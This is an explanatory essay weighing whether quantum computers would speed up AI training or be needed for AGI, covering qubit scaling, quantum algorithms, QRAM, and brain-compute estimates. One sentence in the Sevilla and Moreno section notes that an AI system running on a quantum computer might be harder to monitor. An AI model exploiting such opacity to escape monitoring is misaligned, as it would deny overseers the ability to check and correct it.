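Google's leading chip had 53 qubits in 2019 and 105 in 2024, a doubling time of about five years. At that rate, a million-qubit machine would arrive in the 2090s. This forecast is too pessimistic because it is based only on the number of qubits, and companies spent those years making qubits more reliable. But to reach its goal of a million qubits by the end of the decade, Google would have to increase the number almost ten-thousandfold in a few years, far faster than it has so far.

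The larger problem with Neven's law is that it measures how hard a quantum chip is to simulate on a classical computer. Going from 53 to 105 qubits multiplies the number of amplitudes by more than 10^15, so the work of simulating the chip by tracking every amplitude has grown enormously. Aaronson thinks that simulating the best experiments with about 100 qubits is now beyond any existing classical method. But those experiments mostly produce random samples from a distribution that physicists chose because it is hard to simulate, which brings the machine no closer to an AI chip's speed at arithmetic. Even if the law held perfectly, it wouldn't support Dettmers's expectation that quantum computers might overtake classical ones between 2035 and 2037 at the calculations AI needs.

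### Doubts that large machines will ever work

Some researchers doubt that a million-qubit computer would work even if someone built it. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), physicists had shown mathematically by 1996 that error correction lets a noisy quantum computer efficiently imitate a perfect one, provided that the noise is not too strong or too strongly correlated. The philosopher Amit Hagar argues that engineers need to check this condition on real machines instead of assuming it. Google's hourly bursts illustrate why, since a burst that hits 30 neighbouring qubits together is strongly correlated noise.

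In an exchange under Aaronson's July 2026 post, Hagar called it an empirical question whether anyone can build a large quantum computer, and he didn't claim that it's impossible. Aaronson replied that well-tested theories can justify a strong prediction before anyone tests it directly, and that it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if scalable quantum computing turned out to be impossible. Hagar answered that he was refusing to bet, not putting the odds at 50:50. The results from Willow and Helios favour Aaronson because error correction has improved with size as the theory predicts, at least up to distance 7. They don't show whether that will continue in machines ten thousand times larger.

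The physicist Tim Palmer does predict a hard limit. In ordinary quantum mechanics, an amplitude can take any value in a continuous range. *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (Palmer, 2025) proposes that only certain values are possible and that gravity determines their spacing. Each qubit then carries a finite number of bits, L, so N qubits carry N × L bits. But ordinary quantum mechanics needs 2^(N+1) − 2 numbers to describe N qubits, a count that roughly doubles with each added qubit.

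Beyond a certain number of qubits, there is less than one bit for each of these numbers. If L were 1,000, for example, 12 qubits would carry 12,000 bits for 8,190 numbers, which is enough, but 13 qubits would carry only 13,000 bits for 16,382 numbers. Palmer thinks L is vastly larger in practice, and estimates that the limit is between 200 and 400 qubits for current technologies and will never exceed 1,000. Past that point, he expects the exponential advantage of methods such as Shor's to stop growing. Since Gidney's method needs about 1,400 logical qubits, Palmer concludes that no quantum computer will ever break RSA-2048.

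If he is right, a million-qubit computer could still exist, but it would have little of the power people want it for, and AGI would have to come from another kind of machine. His theory has no experimental support so far, because it makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics for small numbers of qubits. PostQuantum's *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn’t* (2026) reports that some security professionals nevertheless took the theory as a reason to delay replacing vulnerable encryption.

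Palmer expects a test could be possible within five years. Aaronson replied that he is glad the theory makes such a clear prediction and hopes its supporters won't revise the prediction if it fails. One possible early test is a smaller code-breaking problem that Pappalardo and colleagues propose as a milestone on the way to RSA-2048. It would take 208 logical qubits, at the bottom of Palmer's range, and about 6,700 cat qubits. Classical computers can already solve it, so researchers could check the quantum computer's answer.

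## Whether quantum algorithms would speed up machine learning

An error-corrected machine like Gidney's would do roughly 10^4 reliable operations a second, while a single AI chip does about 10^15. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, current quantum technology is unlikely ever to do elementary operations faster than classical computers. Any advantage therefore has to come from algorithms that need far fewer operations. Several such algorithms exist in theory, but most of their promised gains shrink or disappear when every step of the job is counted.

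### Grover search and the square-root law

Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps instead of about N. Suppose, generously, that either machine can check one possibility in one step. The chip then takes N / 10^15 seconds and the quantum computer takes √N / 10^4 seconds. Both take 10^7 seconds, or about four months, when N is 10^22, and the chip is faster for any smaller N.

AI developers own far more than one chip, and a cluster of 100,000 can divide the search and do 10^20 steps a second. This raises the break-even point to 10^32 possibilities, a search that would take about 30,000 years. Quantum computers gain less from dividing a search, since a hundred of them finish only ten times sooner than one. It would take 100,000 quantum computers to bring the break-even time back to four months.

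Checking a possibility also takes more than one step in practice. If it takes 1,000 steps on both machines, the quantum computer would have to run for about 300 years, rather than four months, to break even with a single chip.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, derived a general formula for this comparison. Suppose the quantum computer needs M checks and the classical one needs M^d, so that d = 2 is a quadratic speedup. The break-even time is

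T = t_Q × (S × t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

where t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum and one classical check, and S is how much faster the classical computer gets by using many processors at once. They applied it to simulated annealing, a method that looks for good solutions by making random changes and gradually accepting fewer that make things worse. One step takes 440 milliseconds on their quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical processor.

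| Speedup | Break-even against one processor | Break-even when S is a million |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 40 days |
| Quartic | 3 minutes | 5 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a speedup that researchers think they have for this task. The other rows show how much a better algorithm would help. Faster hardware would also help, but even if Toffoli gates took a hundredth of the time, the break-even time against classical computation sped up a thousandfold would still be 32 days.

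*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reached the same conclusion with a different method. It considered a hypothetical quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits that had to beat one classical chip within two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, each check could use only 68 yes-or-no logic operations, too few for any serious problem. The paper lists many machine learning training methods among the likely dead ends. Babbush's co-authors at Google included Neven and Gidney, and Häner and Troyer did their work at Microsoft, so these estimates come from companies that want quantum computers to succeed.

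Grover's algorithm is also a poor fit for training. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has about 2^(1.6 trillion) possible settings if each parameter has 16 bits. Grover would reduce a blind search through them to about 2^(800 billion) steps, which is still far too many to be practical. Ordinary training succeeds because the computer calculates the gradient at each step, which gives the direction in which to change every parameter at once, so it doesn't have to search blindly.

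### Solving linear equations

Machine learning relies heavily on linear algebra, so the algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009 raised higher hopes. It solves systems of the form Ax = b, where A is a table of known coefficients, b is a list of known values and x is the list of N unknowns. A classical computer has to deal with every unknown, so its work grows at least in proportion to N. The quantum algorithm's running time, as Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) give it in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, is proportional to

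log(N) × s² × κ² / ε

Here s is roughly the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, and ε is the error that the user will accept. The condition number, κ, measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the inputs. Since N enters only through its logarithm, the speedup is exponential, but it comes with conditions:

- Each row of A has few non-zero entries, and the computer can find them quickly.
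- The condition number is small. If κ is 1,000, it multiplies the running time by a million.
- The computer can quickly turn b into a quantum state.
- The user doesn't need the whole of x.

The last condition follows from the form of the algorithm's output, which is a state of the qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x. Forty qubits can hold a trillion entries, but a measurement returns only one position in the list and destroys the state. Recovering all trillion entries would take at least a trillion runs, which cancels the exponential speedup. The algorithm is useful for someone who wants a single summary of x, such as the total heat from one part of an electrical network.

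Training has this problem because it must produce the model's parameters. Wolf's team estimated the computing resources needed for a proposal by Liu and colleagues to train a neural network with this kind of algorithm. The method approximates each training update with a formula that contains products of parameters. It treats each product as a new unknown to make the equations linear, then combines the equations for many training steps into one system. With 100 billion parameters and products of up to three of them, each step has about 10^33 unknowns, which a quantum state could hold in about 110 qubits.

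The estimates below assume that only 100 parameters matter in the end:

| What the comparison counts | Parameters at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 1,000 | 30 years |
| Loading inputs and reading out the answer as well | 1 million | 300 billion years |
| The whole of training, against standard training | 10^21 | Over 3 trillion years |

Reading out 100 parameters to the accuracy that Wolf and colleagues require takes about ten billion runs. Setting up the equations also takes an ordinary computer as long as one standard training step. The quantum method needs this setup once for every 100 steps, so it could be at most about 100 times faster, however large the model. If a tenth of the parameters mattered, as in a heavily pruned network, it would never be as fast as standard training.

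Several of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. It does each of its slowest operations in 10 nanoseconds, while the classical computer runs at only 10^9 FLOP/s, a millionth of an AI chip's speed. Two other assumptions favour the classical computer. The estimate uses an older quantum solver, because nobody has published a full resource estimate for the newer ones, and it assumes the quantum computer doesn't work in parallel. Going by the formulas alone, a newer solver might be several hundred thousand times faster, but break-even would still be millions of years away.

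### Loading data and quantum memory

Large language models train on trillions of tokens. If a quantum computer performed 10,000 operations a second and read one token per operation, a single pass over 15 trillion tokens would take about 48 years.

A machine that loaded data into many qubits in parallel would be much faster. Hoefler and colleagues assume that all 10,000 of their logical qubits can do this, which gives a billion bits a second and would load the same text in about three days. But one GPU takes in data 10,000 times faster. Quantum algorithms also often need to read the data many times, and without a special memory each read can require another pass through all of it. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers suit problems with a lot of computation and little data, but training a language model requires a lot of both.

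Many quantum machine learning algorithms assume they can access data quickly through quantum random-access memory, or QRAM. Ordinary memory takes an address and returns what is stored there, while QRAM would take a superposition of addresses and return the matching superposition of contents in one quick operation. In a common design, the address passes through a branching tree of switches. A tree for a trillion entries needs only 40 levels, so a query could be fast. But the tree contains about a trillion switches, and a query in superposition can involve all of them.

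The resources needed to run a quantum random access memory (QRAM) depend on whether its switches need outside control. Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, call a memory that needs such control active, and prove that using one removes most of the quantum advantage in linear algebra on very large problems. A passive memory would answer queries without outside control, but they think existing proposals are unlikely to lead to one that can grow large while using few resources. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, object that running a large QRAM takes so many classical processors that those processors could often solve the problem without a quantum computer.

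### Tang's classical algorithms

Some exponential speedups credited to quantum algorithms turned out not to need a quantum computer. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any known classical method. Two years later, Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential gap.

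The quantum recommendation algorithm assumes that the data is stored in a structure from which the computer can quickly prepare a quantum state. Tang saw that the same structure would let a classical computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. People's tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns, so a modest sample of customers and products is enough to make good recommendations, and neither algorithm has to read the whole table. Tang and others then found similar classical methods for principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns in a data set, and for some systems of linear equations.

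The early classical algorithms were too slow to use in practice, and as Zhao and colleagues note, a smaller quantum speedup for recommendations remains. The classical methods also work only when a few patterns dominate the data, so they don't cover all the systems that the 2009 algorithm can solve. A fast classical method for all of them would let ordinary computers simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which most experts think is impossible.

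Tang's work shows that an exponential speedup over known classical methods may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough for a better classical algorithm. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) therefore calls for strong evidence that an advantage will last. Factoring meets this standard well because researchers have searched for a fast classical method for decades without finding one. They have had much less time to look for classical rivals to each new quantum algorithm for machine learning.

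### Trainable quantum circuits and barren plateaus

Another approach is to use a quantum circuit as the model. The circuit's gates have adjustable angles, which work like a neural network's parameters. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times to estimate how wrong its output is, and a classical computer adjusts the angles to reduce the error.

To train a quantum circuit, the classical computer needs to know whether a small change in one of the circuit's angles makes the error larger or smaller. In many circuits, the resulting change in the error shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call this a barren plateau because the error is almost the same in every direction, so the computer can't tell which adjustment would reduce it. A circuit that can reach almost any quantum state spreads the effect of each angle over an enormous number of possibilities, so very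 little of it appears in the one quantity the computer measures.

Suppose the effect of an adjustment halves with every two qubits added. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs, so the number of runs doubles with every qubit. At 50 qubits, each adjustment would need about 10^15 runs, which would take over 3,000 years at 10,000 runs a second.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, for example by using few layers of gates or building in the symmetries of the problem. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) examined the widely used restrictions in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* In each case, the restriction that made the circuit trainable also confined the relevant part of the calculation to a small space that a classical computer could track. Some of the classical simulations need initial measurements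 from a quantum computer, but none needs a quantum computer during training.

This is a pattern across known cases, not a general theorem. Cerezo's team constructed a very contrived exception and pointed out that well-chosen starting angles might avoid the flat regions. Even where classical simulation is possible in principle, it may be slow enough to leave the quantum computer a modest advantage. Most importantly, a large quantum circuit might work better than the theory predicts. Deep learning succeeded largely through trial and error, and nobody has yet had a large error-corrected quantum computer to experiment on.

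Small experiments give little sign of an advantage so far. *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers inserted quantum circuits into a model with about 890 million parameters or used them to replace parts of it. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 79%, depending on where the circuit went. Training took between 3.2 and 7.8 hours, compared with 6.6 hours for the fully classical model. The shorter times are hard to interpret because the quantum versions stopped training sooner once they were no longer improving.

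*Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (2026) finds that the time and energy a quantum processor needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of qubits, while those needed for a full classical simulation of the same circuit grow much faster. This advantage matters only if the circuit is worth running. A developer would compare it with the best classical training method, which doesn't involve simulating qubits.

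### Advantages that researchers have proved

Quantum computers have proven advantages in learning when the data is quantum. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a learner who can store quantum states and measure two copies together may need exponentially fewer copies than one who has to measure each copy separately. A physicist could use this advantage to study a new material or the output of a quantum sensor. The result doesn't apply to text, images or computer code, which the learner receives as ordinary bits.

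In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues proved an exponential quantum advantage in memory for ordinary data. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, reads random samples one at a time and discards each after use. It works by adding up small rotations. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, each either 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs to reverse the sign of the amplitude for every entry that is 1. Each time a sample shows that an entry is 1, the computer turns that entry's amplitude a thousandth of the way towards the opposite sign. After a million samples, each entry has come up 1,000 times, give or take about 3%, so the turns for each entry that is 1 add up to almost exactly a full reversal.

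The quantum computer never stores the table. For problems of size N, the number of qubits it needs grows only as a power of log N. The team proved that no classical machine with substantially less than N units of memory can do the same tasks from the same number of samples, even with unlimited computing time. The tasks include sorting items into two classes and finding the main pattern in a data set. Using classical simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, the team calculated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that use between ten thousand and a million times as many units of memory. The team relied on simulations because no existing machine could run the full method.

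The proof of the classical limit relies on specially constructed hard cases, in which useful information is scattered across many noisy samples. A method that works on every data set must handle these cases, but real data may be easier. A classical computer with enough memory to hold the data takes a number of steps comparable to the quantum method, and may well finish sooner because its operations are faster. The number of samples the quantum method needs grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm accesses the data, so an algorithm that accesses the data 100 times needs 10,000 times as many samples as one that accesses it once.

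For language models, the memory this saves is cheap. At four bytes each, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which would cost about $7,000 at the 2020 price of solid-state storage. The 48 years it could take to read them is a much bigger problem. The saving is more attractive when there is too much data to store. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which may keep only one in a hundred thousand of the events it records. He also writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for systems such as large language models.

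Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, points out that such a machine has to preserve its quantum state through the whole stream of samples and accept new data in the middle of a calculation. Current quantum platforms mostly run circuits that users prepare in advance. Markidis tried preparing circuits this way for a DNA sequence-matching task, but they were too long for today's devices, and storing them in advance gives up the guaranteed memory saving.

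Other researchers are extending the theory. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) applies it to problems about networks. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) studies a harder setting, where requests are mixed in with the data and the computer has to keep a quantum state ready for them. This is the most promising work on quantum learning from ordinary data so far, but it has not yet produced a faster way to train a neural network.

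### Better chips through quantum simulation

Quantum computers might also help AI indirectly, by simulating materials that lead to better classical chips. This route avoids the data problem because a molecule or crystal takes little data to describe, even though it is hard to simulate. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses of quantum computers.

According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), such work should need between 10^9 and 10^12 quantum operations. At 10^4 operations a second, that would take between a day and three years, so a million-qubit machine could finish the smaller calculations in a reasonable time. Finding the lowest-energy state is a problem for materials as well as molecules, but a material that cools settles into a state that is stable against small changes. *The vast world of quantum advantage*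 describes a proof that quantum computers can find such states efficiently. The proof also shows that classical computers can't do this in general unless they can match quantum computers on a much wider range of problems.

After a quantum computer simulates a material, engineers would still have to make it, show that it improves a transistor or memory cell, and manufacture billions of those components with few faults. If the first suitable quantum computers arrive in the early 2030s, AI developers probably wouldn't benefit from better chips until several years later. With those chips, AGI might arrive sooner or cost less, but it would still run on a classical computer.

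### Sevilla and Moreno's assessment

In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* (2019), Jaime Sevilla, who later co-wrote the forecast of quantum computing timelines, and Pablo Moreno suggest treating a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator". It may run some known calculations much faster, but they don't expect it to give researchers new ideas about how intelligence works. They say it could create a compute overhang, a surplus of computing power that suddenly makes existing but inefficient algorithms practical. They call their analysis exploratory and leave open whether quantum machine learning will make AI much more capable.

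They also noted that nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it is running, so an AI system that used one might be harder to monitor. They didn't think this should change the priorities of safety research at the time. Most of that research concerned how to give AI systems the right goals and didn't depend on the hardware.

Their view has held up fairly well. A compute overhang requires a large speedup on calculations that matter to AI, and seven years later nobody has found one that remains after counting the time needed to load data and read out results. Zhao and colleagues have shown that a quantum computer can offer a different advantage, using less memory, but they showed this for fairly simple kinds of learning.

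This conclusion would change if a quantum algorithm could train a model as capable as today's with at least a quartic speedup over the best classical method. The comparison would have to include loading, error correction and readout, and the speedup would have to survive a few years of attempts to match it classically. Such a speedup is most likely to be useful for problems that need little data but a lot of computation. For example, an AI system that learns mathematics by proving theorems can start from a short list of axioms and produce its own training examples. This would avoid the 48 years of loading, but no known quantum algorithm offers a large enough speedup for this kind of learning.

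A low-overhead passive QRAM would also matter, because it would make several algorithms useful that now fail because loading data takes too many resources. A large trainable quantum circuit that beat the best classical models in total running time would matter too, even if nobody could explain why it did. Any of these would be a good reason to use quantum computers for AI, but would not prove that AGI has to wait for them.

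## How much computation human-level AI needs

No known quantum algorithm would make up for a shortage of classical computing power, so it matters whether AGI faces such a shortage. The usual way to find out is to estimate how much computation the human brain does, because the brain is the only working example of general intelligence. Dettmers's estimate is ten million times higher than Byrnes's, mostly because Dettmers thinks a computer has to copy more of a neuron's inner activity.

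### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. Joseph Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He puts most weight on a count of the signals that pass between neurons, which he explains in a shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020):

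1. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, and each time it sends a signal through its synapses.
3. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals therefore pass through synapses every second.
4. Calculating a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A model of the brain also has to calculate whether each neuron fires and how the brain learns, but Carlsmith thinks the same range probably covers both. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that AGI would need more than 10^21. A current AI chip does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so his best guess is one chip, and his range is a hundredth of a chip to a hundred chips.

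The count leaves out most of the chemistry inside cells because, Carlsmith argues, a process inside a neuron affects what the brain can do only by changing the signals the neuron sends. Many of these processes are also slow, so a computer wouldn't have to update them often. If simulating a chemical change at each of 10^15 synapses took 1,000 operations once a minute, it would add less than 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

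Carlsmith checked the result against parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate. One image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. If this task takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a network would need 100 times more computation to match a person, the whole brain comes to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these two assumptions "very made-up". Similar estimates based on the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on which retina model he scales up.

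He also looked at energy. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on 20 watts, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so no conventional computer could do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the same power. The brain may not work by anything like FLOPs, so this isn't a strict ceiling on what AGI needs, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

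All of these numbers are uncertain. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations. If researchers can't yet say which details matter in 302 neurons, they can't be sure which matter in the human brain's 10^11. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their field as a whole.

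### Dettmers's million chips

Dettmers (2015) arrived at about 10^21 FLOP/s because he counted processing inside each neuron. A neuron's dendrites, which branch like a tree, can produce electrical spikes of their own, and these amplify the signals on neighbouring branches. Dettmers compared this to a step in convolutional networks, the leading image-recognition systems of the time, that keeps only the strongest signal in each small area. He concluded that a single neuron is about as complex as a whole convolutional network with two layers. His total comes from multiplying:

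86 billion neurons × 200 steps a second × (10,000 synapses × 5 moments) × (250 dendrite branches × 5 moments) = 1.075 × 10^21

He included five recent moments because electric charge lingers in a neuron, so earlier signals still affect it.

Dettmers's formula implies 8.6 × 10^14 synapses, which is within Carlsmith's range. The estimates differ because Dettmers assumes that the computer updates every synapse 200 times a second and uses 6,250 operations per update, while Carlsmith counts at most one signal per synapse each second and 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying 200 by 6,250 gives 1.25 million operations per synapse per second, which accounts for the whole gap between Dettmers's figure and 10^15.

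Byrnes objects that Dettmers's formula pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch, although each synapse sits on only one. The effect is largest in Purkinje cells, which are huge neurons in the cerebellum. Dettmers gives each one 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches, or a billion pairs. His formula therefore gives 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for Purkinje cells alone, though only about one in 860 neurons is a Purkinje cell. Byrnes would add up the signals on each branch first and then combine the branches. He would also keep a running total of past signals and skip synapses that haven't fired recently. He calculated that these changes would lower the overall figure about 50,000-fold, to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's range.

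Dettmers considers his figure a lower bound because it leaves out learning, chemical signalling, changes in gene activity and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He also thinks it "rather arrogant" to expect programmers to find better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns. He argues that evolution heavily optimises any organ that uses as much energy as the brain does.

Evolution, however, had to build brains from slow, noisy cells that grow from a limited genome, and it could never start again with a new design. Dettmers is right that nobody can disprove the claim that better algorithms will turn up. But he is arguing that classical computers will fall short, and to show that, he needs to know the least computation that any design could use. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge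 but not the minimum needed.

If Dettmers is right that the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, matching it would take about 1.1 million AI chips, roughly twice as many as xAI reportedly has. That would be a very expensive way to do one person's work, but it is physically possible. Fugaku, a leading supercomputer of 2020, did about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the thousandfold to ten-thousandfold gain Dettmers allowed for would raise this to between 4 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^21, a range that includes his estimate for the brain. His conclusion that computers will fall far short therefore depends on the processes he left out of his estimate, or on communication between chips wasting most of a large machine's speed.

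Simulating the brain in more detail could take much more computation. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who estimated that simulating the brain molecule by molecule in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, or 400 trillion AI chips. Chapman had this kind of simulation in mind when he said that AGI would need a quantum computer.

### Byrnes's gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, could run AGI at human speed. The card does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. By AGI he means a system that can match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology. But he assumes researchers have had about three years to make the system more efficient, and the first AGI could need far more computing power.

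Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and lowers the inputs. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because he traced the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He assumes 1 FLOP per signal, citing a proposal that dendrites mostly do simple logic. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then divide by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip without imitating neurons. He admits he doesn't justify the 100, and uses 10^14 as a cautious upper limit.

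| Estimate for running AGI | FLOP/s | AI chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | One tenth |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 1 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 100 |
| Dettmers | 1.075 × 10^21 | 1.1 million |

At 40% utilization, each of these would take two and a half times as many chips.

Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, far more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the PC, but he kept his 75% estimate. If AGI has to store a number for every synapse, it would need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, which would take hundreds or thousands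 of chips to hold.

He worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. That seems quite likely for the first AGI, because developers have so far improved AI largely by using more compute.

### Training and the biological anchors

A model that runs on one chip may still be very expensive to train. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the compute for training transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The figures below, from a summary by Epoch AI, are for the algorithms of 2020:

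| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | AI chips running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 320,000 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 3 billion |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 32 billion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 1 trillion |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 320 trillion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 3 × 10^18 |

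She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these are too low.

The lifetime anchor treats a person's first 32 years as a training run. That is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP. By 2022, Google had used more than twice that to train its language model PaLM, which wasn't AGI, so artificial systems learn less than a child does from the same computation. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher than the 10^24 figure, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

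The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode. Finding intelligence by blind search would take this much computation, and engineers should be able to find it with less.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. For these, she assumes a model that does as much computation per second of thought as a brain and has as many parameters as a present-day network of that size would have. She then estimates the number of training examples it needs from measured trends. She called the horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped, her largest source of uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses 10^15 FLOP per second of thought and needs 10^14 examples. If each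 example lasts a second, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If each lasts a year, because the model is learning to run a company, training takes 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

The genome anchor also starts from the brain's speed, but its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It assumes a long horizon because each step of evolution took as long as a creature needed to live and reproduce.

### Does the brain set the requirement?

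The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues this through an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations a second and worked out when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed when he predicted, but AGI didn't follow.

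Yudkowsky argues that the more AGI's builders know about intelligence, the less compute they need, though nobody knows how much less. He is confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do almost everything in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel work by doing it one step at a time, but slow parallel parts can't imitate a long chain of steps that each depend on the last.

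Cotra's approach partly allows for this. She asked when developers could afford to train a very large model by known methods, and a better method would only make that date earlier. She also included a term for improving algorithms, and expected researchers to find routes she hadn't modelled over several decades. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by blogger Scott Alexander, adds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends in compute and efficiency.

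Smooth progress doesn't reveal where AGI lies on the scale, though, so Yudkowsky's objection still stands.

### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's median date was around 2050. According to Alexander, she was close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later figure was 200%. Together with smaller underestimates, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

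Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her largest error concerned algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky had called much harder to quantify than computing power.

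GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth brings effective compute to about 10^29 FLOP, which is past the lifetime anchor but nearly a thousand times below the next anchor, 10^32. If that growth continued, developers would reach 10^32 in about three years and the evolution anchor's 10^41 in under twelve. At Todd's slower rate, with compute and algorithms each improving by 50% a year, reaching them would take about 8 and 34 years. The growth rate, discussed in "How far classical computing can still grow", therefore matters as much as the choice of anchor.

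Alexander reports that putting the newer growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model moves its AGI date to 2030. He sees this as support for the method, but only the inputs have been checked against what happened. The anchors will remain untested until someone builds AGI, or trains a model with far more computation than they specify and doesn't get AGI.

### What classical chips already do

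Existing AI systems provide more direct evidence, and the leading ones all run on classical chips. By May 2026, they were writing GPU kernels well enough to impress Fu, and one was completing about half of the METR tasks that take humans 16 hours.

Such systems can use little computation compared with the brain. The imaginary 100-billion-parameter model from earlier needs 200 billion FLOP per token. At a person's reading speed of three or four words a second, that is about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. If the model wrote a thousand tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer and still answered at that speed, it would need about 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as his best guess.

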